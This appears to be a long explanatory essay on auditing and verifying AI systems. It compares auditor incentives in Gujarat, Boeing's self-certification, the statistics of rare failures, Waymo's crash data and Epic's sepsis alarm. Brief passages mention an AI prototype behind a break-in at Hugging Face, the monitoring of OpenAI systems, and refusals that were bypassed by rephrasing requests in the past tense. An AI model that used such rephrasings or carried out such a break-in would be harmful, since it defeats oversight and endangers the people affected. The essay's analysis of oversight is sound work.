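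When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high ranking for a version tuned for conversation, and disclosed the tuning in the small print. The downloadable version later ranked about 30 places lower.

As one remedy, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results, as many scientists do. Readers can then see which registered tests were not reported. This works only if somebody notices tests that a developer ran without registering them.

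### Reasons not to look

A developer wants a low score on a test for dangerous abilities and can get one by not trying very hard, whereas on a leaderboard it wants a high score and gains by trying many times. Testers often have to give a model better instructions, extra tools or additional training to bring out what it can do, and if they give up early, the model looks safer than it is.

A company may do better still by not running the test. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that its product has a serious fault. A $1 million test would show whether it does, and a repair would cost $30 million. Selling the product with the fault would cause other people $200 million of harm, but victims would trace only a tenth of it to the company, so it would pay $20 million. If the company had known about the fault, it would pay $60 million instead, because courts would punish the concealment.

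A company that tests will repair any fault it finds, because the repair costs $30 million and leaving a known fault in place would cost it $60 million. Testing therefore costs the company $7 million on average ($1 million for the test, plus a one-in-five chance of a $30 million repair). Not testing costs it $4 million on average, because it has a one-in-five chance of losing $20 million to an undiscovered fault. The company saves an average of $3 million by not testing, even though testing would prevent an average of $40 million of harm.

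Raising the penalty for concealment would not change this, because a company that never tests has no results to conceal. But if the company had to pay $60 million whether or not it knew, not testing would cost $12 million, and it would run the test. In Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell's model in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), a duty to disclose known risks can similarly lead firms to learn less about their products, but not if firms must pay for all the harm they cause, however careful they were. Where firms do not face that liability, a duty to disclose works best alongside a duty to test.

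### When the manufacturer does the checking

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. Many of the people who checked Boeing's compliance for the FAA on the 737 MAX were paid by Boeing.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing later gave MCAS much more power over the tail and extended it to low speeds. According to Boeing's 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, two of its pilots deceived the FAA staff who set airlines' training requirements, and those staff left MCAS out of their report. Boeing had a strong reason to keep training short, since it had promised one airline a $1 million discount per plane if pilots needed simulator time. In October 2018 and March 2019,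 faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and 346 people died in the crashes.

Delegation made sense because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone in government, and the FAA could not have hired enough people to repeat their work. Commercial flying had also become extremely safe under this system. But a regulator that delegates because it knows less than the manufacturer will struggle to tell when the manufacturer's staff have left something out. Pressure may also make it harder for those staff to do the work properly. In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators later published, 39% of respondents who did the delegated work said they had perceived undue pressure.

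Brundage and colleagues conclude from the case that AI companies should not certify themselves, and that overseers without technical expertise tend to become "rubber stamps". Congress limited self-certification in 2020. Outside auditors, who seem the obvious alternative, also depend on someone to pay them.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire outside auditors since 1996. Its High Court introduced the scheme because government inspections seemed to be failing. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure its air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. The written safeguards were strict. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for inaccurate reports, and could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row.

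Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost an estimated 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half, chosen at random, under new rules:

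- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

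The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of those plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with what the plants were releasing.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

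Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, when the true share was about 56%. False reports of compliance therefore made up 29% of all readings. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. These figures imply that under the old rules, a report that a pollutant was within the limit was true at most 66% of the time, not much better than the 56% chance without the report. Under the new rules, such a report could be true up to 92% of the time.

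Some firms audited plants under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all of the overall reduction came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern, since honest reports changed behaviour where they were likely to bring heavy penalties. The regulator ordered closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those against plants less than 50% over the limit.

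Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. Part of the pollution effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and the estimate shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers limit the influence of extreme readings. About 30% of plants filed no audit report in a typical year under either system. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one mattered. But reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own.

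### What carries over to AI

The strongest lesson for AI is that the terms on which auditors work can matter more than who they are. Honest auditors with a code of ethics are not enough if the client can replace them with more agreeable ones. The problem also occurs outside Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite research on two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the first agency probably had more business to lose.

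Copying the reform for AI would be harder. The colleges could repeat an auditor's measurement because there was a legal limit and a standard way to measure a pollutant. Parts of an AI audit can also be repeated. A second team can rerun the same test on the same version of a model, or check a sample of records to see whether a safeguard was on. But two competent auditors may disagree in good faith about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. If a regulator paid auditors for agreeing with the second team, they might learn to guess what that team would say.

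Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. The Gujarat experiment had 34 to 42 audit firms, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide specialise in assessing the safety of the most advanced AI. Auditors also need time to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where this is the case, as in finance, but these give the auditor and the company more time to become friendly.

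Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant down, but an honest AI audit may change little if nobody has decided what happens to a developer that fails it.

### How AI's assessors get access and money

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessors at the start of 2026 had only the access that ordinary customers had. The few with earlier or deeper access usually had days or weeks to work, under confidential contracts that each developer negotiated separately. Developers often declined to rule out training on the assessors' test questions, which could make the tests unreliable for later models. Some assessors have since seen much more, including METR and Redwood Research in their work at OpenAI, but the developer still decided whom to invite.

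Philanthropies and developers fund the assessors. An assessor can avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no fee, as METR and Redwood did for the Hugging Face investigation. But it still needs the developer's cooperation to get access to the next model. If its reputation and research depend on that access, it may soften a criticism even if nobody asks it to.

In financial auditing, regulators worry about an auditor's independence when a single client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its fees. AI auditors would find it hard to stay below that. A firm that earned all its fees equally from six developers would get almost 17% from each. Selling other services to the same clients makes an auditor more dependent on them. Enron, for example, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $27 million for consulting and $25 million for the audit.

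Brundage and colleagues list several other ways to pay for audits. A regulator could collect fees from developers and distribute them to auditors, much as the central fund did in Gujarat. An industry body could do the same with a levy. Hospitals and banks that rely on a model could pay for its audit, or insurers could, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer's losses are capped by its policy, so it has less reason to pay for checks on a catastrophe far larger than it would cover. Customers would have little reason to pay for checks that protect strangers. A compulsory pool, with somebody other than the developer choosing the auditor, seems the most promising option for harms to third parties, but it needs a law and a competent administrator. Brundage and colleagues do not choose a payment model, and call for progress on the question by the end of 2026.

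They also want a body to oversee auditors, like the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect firms that audit listed companies. An equivalent for AI could set standards, review a sample of audits and withdraw accreditation from careless firms. There is reason to expect only modest gains, because the accounting board's inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for inattention to detail and for ticking boxes. Even so, the repeat measurements in Gujarat suggest that auditors behave better when they expect their work to be checked.

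### Four levels of assurance

An audit can involve three weeks with one model or years inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much the auditor still had to take on trust.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of what the company says about itself | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
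| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | That the parts it samples are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving it | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Not yet feasible; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | That nobody has found a wholly new way around the checks | Not yet feasible; possibly late 2027 |

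At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests on several versions of one system and read a limited set of internal documents. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and obvious gaps in the paperwork, but they are unlikely to notice if staff ignore the written procedures. At AAL-2, auditors rerun some of the company's tests, interview staff in several departments, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting, but it can miss a secret training run.

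AAL-3 gives auditors the authority to examine anything in the company, and AAL-4 is meant to withstand deliberate deception by a well-funded and skilled company. AAL-4 would involve unannounced inspections, several teams with no ties to each other, and records of computing use that nobody could alter undetected. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need this level to trust each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. Much of the technology needed for AAL-4 does not exist yet. For example, auditors would have to account for nearly all of a company's computing power to be confident that it had not trained a model in secret.

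METR and Redwood had some of the access that AAL-2 calls for when they examined OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer, but the exercise lasted three weeks instead of months and did not cover the whole company.

A weakness of the scheme is that it does not require a third party to pay auditors below AAL-3. At AAL-2, auditors must spread their income among clients and observe waiting periods when they change jobs, but a developer can still hire and pay them. The audits that are feasible now are therefore the most exposed to the problem that made Gujarat's reports unreliable. Third-party payment requires no new technology, so there is no obvious reason to delay it until AAL-3.

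### What a clean report covers

Even an honest report can mislead a reader who takes it to cover more than it does. Accountants call this the "expectations gap". Much of the public believes an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance.

Brundage and colleagues write that an AAL-1 auditor might conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A customer may remember this as "the auditors said it was safe". The auditor's conclusion does not cover what longer testing might find, known kinds of attack, unreliable help, or the developer's other models.

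A developer may have dozens of versions of a model, including research prototypes and tools for its own staff. An audit of its best-known product can be accurate but miss a more dangerous system, such as the prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in. Findings also go out of date. A developer can give a model access to a new tool or loosen a filter in an afternoon, and customers are then using a slightly different system from the one that passed. Brundage and colleagues propose that each report list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changes.

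### Audit duties and pledges in 2026

Illinois was the first US state to require annual outside audits of AI developers' safety practices, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and the audits become mandatory on 1 January 2028. The requirement covers developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using over 10^26 operations. New York requires only one independent audit, when a developer becomes large enough for its law to apply, according to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

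Under the Illinois law, the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the full reports, and the public gets a redacted summary. This solves part of the secrecy problem, because officials can see what the company has removed. The attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, which is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold. Private citizens cannot sue under the law.

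An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework. This makes the audit fairly objective, but it also lets a developer with modest or vague promises pass easily. Developers must also employ the auditors themselves, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Late amendments clarified what qualifications auditors need and what an audit should include. The qualification rules may keep out incompetent auditors, but Gujarat also had such rules.

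Industry groups objected to the bill for other reasons. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. This objection has some merit, especially where a company's framework uses words such as "adequate". Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that a group representing start-ups complained about the expense. The revenue threshold largely addresses that complaint, because a $1 million audit would cost the smallest covered company about 0.2% of its revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, perhaps because they preferred a light, uniform requirement to a stricter or less predictable one, or because they wanted their competitors to face the same checks.

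Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent outside evaluations, provided they can find qualified assessors. Brundage and colleagues note that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code by January 2026.

Developers have also made promises that no law requires. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). OpenAI named its four organisations in November. Evaluators working inside a company should find it easier to spot gaps between written procedures and daily practice, but this access alone does not stop the company from choosing its evaluators, limiting what they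 see or ending the arrangement.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Its signatories could meet it with anything from a short AAL-1 audit to a much deeper one, so outsiders learn little from the promise of an external auditor until they know who chooses and pays the auditor and what the auditor may publish.

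### Private or public auditors

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the work under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries and keep up with the technology, and that giving one institution so much power over the industry would be risky. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would benefit from the demand. This doesn't make their argument wrong, but it is the kind of interest they would want an auditor to disclose.

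Public testers don't need fees from developers. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which suggests that a government can build real expertise if it is willing to pay. But public testers face other pressures, because a government that wants AI companies to invest in its country, or buys their models for its army, may not welcome a damaging report. Unless the law guarantees the institute access, it also depends on developers to grant it.

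Gujarat turned to private auditors because public inspections seemed to be failing, and the auditors reported far more truthfully once the firms they audited no longer chose or paid them and someone checked their work. This is a good argument for using private auditors for AI, as long as developers don't choose or pay them and a public body has the skill to repeat some of their tests. That body would not need to match the developers' whole staff. In Gujarat, the colleges that checked the auditors' work repeated only one measurement in five, and the auditors didn't know which ones.

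## Why even narrow products are hard to verify

Unlike the pollution in Gujarat, the worst failures of a braking system or an autopilot are so rare that a tester may work for years without seeing one. Even an honest auditor with full access would then have only a run of successes as evidence, which proves less than most people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a product fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out any value of p that would have made a clean run very unlikely. By convention, "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%, so the highest failure rate that the tester cannot rule out is the solution of

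(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the product fails on no more than 1% of uses. To lower that limit to one use in a million, the tester needs three million trials without a failure.

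The result is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A product that has passed 300 trials may never fail, but the trials cannot rule out a failure rate of one in 100 uses.

### A car as safe as a human driver

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car's death rate is no worse, its developer would need about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

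Even a good car would probably fail this test. A car exactly as safe as a human driver has only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and it would have to be about four times as safe to have a 50% chance. If somebody dies, the developer has to estimate the death rate from a handful of deaths, which takes far more driving.

| What the developer wants to show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
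|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none happens in testing | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The size of the rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row is for a developer who also wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so measuring their rate takes about a seventieth of the driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish a car's death rate by test-driving it before release. They added that the benchmark was changing, because human drivers and their cars had also become safer, with deaths falling from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

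### Software that must almost never fail

Some aircraft equipment must have a failure rate below one per billion hours. By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure to show this, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before it failed, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce one failure. (A program does not wear out, and any fault is there from the start. But it fails unpredictably because unusual inputs arrive unpredictably.)

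Engineers had hoped to shorten the process by repairing faults as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would make it reliable enough for the ten-hour flight. But the last fault would be so rare that finding it would take hundreds of thousands of years.

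Engineers can also have three teams write the same program separately and use the output that the majority of versions produce. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers may make mistakes on the same difficult cases. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Voting may still make a system more reliable, but nobody can calculate how reliable by simply multiplying the versions' failure rates.

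Faster testing works best for systems that rarely have to act. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so it is hard to test much faster than it runs. The emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor may have to act only a few times in its life, but a computer can simulate many emergencies in a day. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reports that the system at Sizewell B, a British reactor, was allowed to fail in at most one emergency in ten million. Showing that it met this limit would take 30 million simulated emergencies without a failure, or about a year at one a second. A later reactor design set the limit at one in a billion, which would take 100 computers about a year to test at the same rate.

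Simulation leaves other doubts, though. The simulated emergencies may not resemble real ones, and the program that marks each response as right or wrong may contain a mistake. Littlewood and Strigini point out that as tests get longer, these doubts come to matter more than the number of trials.

Experts still disagree about whether to quantify software reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that it can be done in at least one useful case but thinks it unlikely to be practical in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical systems but recognises that showing extreme reliability this way is very difficult. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based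 Systems*, argued that society could refuse to use software that needs such reliability, or use it and openly accept that confidence in it is limited. That is a political choice about risk, and they did not want engineers to hide it by claiming more than their evidence could prove.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, test conditions match real use, and the product does not change. If any of these assumptions is false, the true failure rate may be higher than the rule's limit.

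A million trips along the same road provide much less evidence than a million independent trials, because a car that handles the road well once will probably do so again. Varied routes help, but testing must also cover driving conditions in roughly the proportions that customers will encounter. Suppose a developer tests a car only in dry weather, but 1% of real driving takes place in heavy rain, where the car causes one death per million miles. The rain adds one death per 100 million miles to the car's overall rate, nearly as many as human drivers cause in all conditions, and dry-weather testing cannot reveal it.

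Updates are harder to deal with because developers usually make them to improve safety. But the earlier miles were driven by the old version, and a repair can introduce a new fault. Strictly, the count of failure-free miles should return to zero after every change. That is excessive if an update only changes the colour of a screen, so a tester has to judge how much of the old evidence still applies. Engineers can often trace which functions are affected by a change to ordinary code, but retraining a neural network can slightly alter its response to every input, which makes it much harder to tell which old results still hold. An outsider who cannot see what changed has no basis for judging this.

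In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's driverless taxis had repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped for children. Cameras on the buses had recorded the incidents. Waymo updated its software, but the district found more cases afterwards, and in December the company issued a recall to fix the software. No child was hurt, so the fault would not have appeared in injury statistics, however many miles the cars had driven.

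### What driverless cars have shown since

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This is almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock had calculated ten years earlier, but the cars have not been free of deaths. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes fatal crashes involving Waymo cars in San Francisco and Arizona, neither of which appears to have been Waymo's fault. (A pedestrian died in a third, in Dallas in August.)

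At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over the same distance, regardless of who was to blame. Two deaths are too few to show a difference, because they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from far below the human figure to about twice it, or 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison, because it includes motorcycles and motorways.

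The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Even if Waymo was lucky and the true average for that distance were 8, the reduction would still be over 85%. There were also 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

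Waymo compiled these figures itself, which is a reason for caution. But it has to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, and it publishes a list of the reports behind its figures so other researchers can repeat the analysis. Hiding a crash would also be risky because the other driver, the police or a hospital may have a record of it.

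Estimating the human crash rate takes more judgement. Waymo's researchers used police records, leaving out motorways and giving more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also adjusted for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The result also depends on the city used for comparison. Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 90% lower than its human benchmark for San Francisco (6.71) and 66% lower than the one for Phoenix (1.95). Reasonable changes to the method affect the size of the benefit but do not remove it.

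In July 2026, an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, also found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, and rear-ended other cars 91% less often, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026). The study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo lists the institute among its research partners, but the insurers that fund the institute need accurate figures.

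Raw crash counts can easily give the opposite impression. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, largely because it put more cars on the road. The Los Angeles Times found that 82 of the 186 crashes Waymo reported there in 2026, as of early October, happened while the Waymo was standing still.

An outsider can therefore be fairly confident that Waymo's cars have been involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets in the five areas. The data do not yet show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths, or that they would do as well on motorways or in snow. Analysts have pointed out that the cars in the data drove only on city roads that Waymo had mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). The results also don't cover driverless cars from Tesla or Amazon's Zoox.

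Waymo's cars drove about 50 million of these miles between April and June 2026. If the company kept one version of its software for those three months and nobody died, the rule of three would put the upper limit on that version's death rate at about 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. Lowering that limit to the human rate would take about 16 months at the same pace, with no deaths and no change of version. So Waymo's long record is as much evidence about how the company develops and runs its cars as about the software in them today.

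Waymo gathered this evidence by carrying passengers on public roads, so it does not contradict Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about testing before release. They had proposed pilot schemes with rules that change as evidence comes in. The people who shared the road with the early cars were part of the test before anyone could know the result.

### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Even a product whose failures are common and easy to count can disappoint if nobody outside the company counts them. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic Systems, an American company that supplies hospitals with patient-record software, offered an alarm that used those records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had published a large test of its accuracy.

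*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the alarm against records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The researchers measured how often the alarm gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Guessing at random would score 50%. Epic reported 76% to 83% in its own documents, but the researchers found 63%.

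At a setting within Epic's recommended range, the alarm missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It also went off during 6,971 hospital stays, and in about 88% of those the patient did not have sepsis. Staff who respond to that many false alarms may start to ignore the alarm.

Epic objected that the researchers had not adjusted the alarm to their hospital, as the company advises customers to do before using it. The objection is fair about how well the alarm could work, but it also means that a hospital could not rely on the published accuracy figures without doing its own study. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. Epic had developed the alarm partly from billing codes, which record what hospitals charge for, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria.

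In 2022 Epic revised the alarm, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use. That may make it more accurate, but each hospital then has a slightly different product, so a good result at one is weaker evidence about the others. A 2024 study, also from Michigan, found that the original alarm did no better than chance when it had only the information available before doctors appeared to suspect sepsis. The alarm seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered. That year, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised its first sepsis tool based on machine learning, from another company, Prenosis. Epic's original alarm had reached hospitals without such a review.

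The researchers could expose the problem because the alarm had a single purpose and the hospital's own records showed whether it worked. They needed nothing from Epic except the scores the hospital already received, but the check still came only after the alarm had been in use for years.

### What makes a narrow product checkable

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a preprint about AI in policing, explains why AI built for one task is easier to check. Before training a face-matching system, for example, developers must decide what counts as a correct match and collect examples with known answers. An outsider can use the same definition to calculate an error rate and compare the rates for different groups of people. Such systems are also slow and expensive to build, so there are few enough for auditors and researchers to keep up.

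Relins and Birks argue that findings about a narrow system in one place are informative about other places, because the task stays the same. The sepsis alarm is a partial counterexample. Its task was the same in every hospital, but patients, record-keeping and treatment differed, and its accuracy in Michigan was well below Epic's figures. When the task is fixed, outsiders know what to measure, but somebody may still have to measure it in each place.

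People also have to agree on what counts as a failure. This is fairly easy when a car injures someone, but it was harder for sepsis, where Epic and the researchers could look at the same patient and disagree about whether the alarm had missed anything.

Someone also has to record the failures, preferably someone other than the developer. Police reports provided that record for Waymo and hospital records did for Epic, although the police and the hospital kept them for purposes other than checking an AI product. Near misses rarely leave such a record, and Austin's school buses were unusual in having cameras.

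For the rarest failures, engineers have to supplement counting with arguments about how the product works. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, so an engineer can test it at the heaviest expected load and skip most lighter ones. This reasoning isn't reliable for software, because a program can handle 9 and 11 correctly and fail at 10. Engineers can compensate by keeping a critical program very simple or by limiting the harm it can do. Littlewood and Strigini note that a nuclear protection system can in principle consist of a few lines of code, which a reviewer can check far more thoroughly than anyone could check a national air traffic control system.

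These arguments have weaknesses too. For example, a formal proof about a program may rest on a false assumption about the hardware. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false, or on how much the practices recommended in safety standards reduce failures.

### Aviation, and what it costs

Commercial aviation meets all these conditions unusually well. A flight control system has a defined job, within known limits of speed and altitude. Regulators agree that a failure that could destroy the aircraft should be "extremely improbable", which usually means less than once in a billion flying hours. Flight recorders preserve what happened in a crash, and public investigators publish the causes. Pilots can report near misses confidentially, so engineers can learn about a hazard before it kills anyone.

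Testing alone could not show that an aircraft meets the one-in-a-billion target. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 100 years to complete three billion hours. Instead, manufacturers duplicate critical equipment, analyse what happens when each part fails, and follow detailed rules for developing software. For the most critical programs, they must link every requirement to the code and to a test, and someone other than the programmer must check much of the work.

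Littlewood and Strigini criticized the software rules of the early 1990s. In their paraphrase, regulators demanded a very low chance of failure, admitted that nobody could prove software met that demand, and then accepted another, insufficient method of certification. Some readers called this a caricature. Defenders of the rules replied that regulators had to accept another method because the proof was infeasible.

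In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop agrees that testing cannot show that software's failure rate is low enough for systems such as avionics. But aircraft can be safer than their software, because a failure causes an accident only if neither the pilots nor a backup system can cope with it. Engineers can also repair a fault across the whole fleet once it appears in one aircraft.

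*Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide between 2018 and 2022, compared with one for every 350,000 between 1968 and 1977. This record is good evidence that the aviation safety system as a whole works, but it cannot show how much the software rules contributed or whether any particular program meets its target. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes also happened under this system.

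Safety on this scale is expensive and slow. The Federal Aviation Administration typically takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft. Manufacturers also have to show that later changes to critical software are safe, which discourages them from making small improvements. The cost of approving a new design is one reason to keep modifying an old one, as Boeing did with the 737. Airlines and manufacturers have to share information about failures that most companies would prefer to keep private. Investigators learned many of aviation's safety rules by studying wreckage, including from crashes that killed passengers and crews.

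## What generality adds to the difficulty

General-purpose AI is harder to check than a braking system or a sepsis alarm because it has no fixed task, and because some of its users will try to make it fail.

### What the tester loses

Without a fixed task, a tester has no full specification to check answers against. Relins and Birks point out that a summary can mislead even if every statement in it is true, because the model left out an important fact or gave too much weight to a minor one. Careful readers may disagree about whether that has happened. Even computer code, which another program can test, can be hard to judge. Relins and Birks cite research from 2025 in which AI-written code frequently passed automatic tests but was still unfit for use.

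Engineers testing a brake can vary a limited set of inputs, namely the speed, the load, the road surface and the pressure on the pedal, and concentrate on the extremes. But a language model accepts any text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 different 20-word messages, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Most of those messages are nonsense, but even sensible messages that mean nearly the same thing can get different answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science of AI risk, describes research in which models that had learned to refuse harmful requests answered them when the researchers rephrased them in the past tense.

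Every day, some users of AI models try to get past the models' safeguards, whereas drivers rarely try to make their brakes fail. When one of these users finds a wording that works, thousands of others can copy it.

Customers also alter the product. A company can give a model new instructions, connect it to company email or retrain it on internal records, and the developer that tested the original may never learn about the change. Developers make frequent changes too, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

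### Thirty million clean trials

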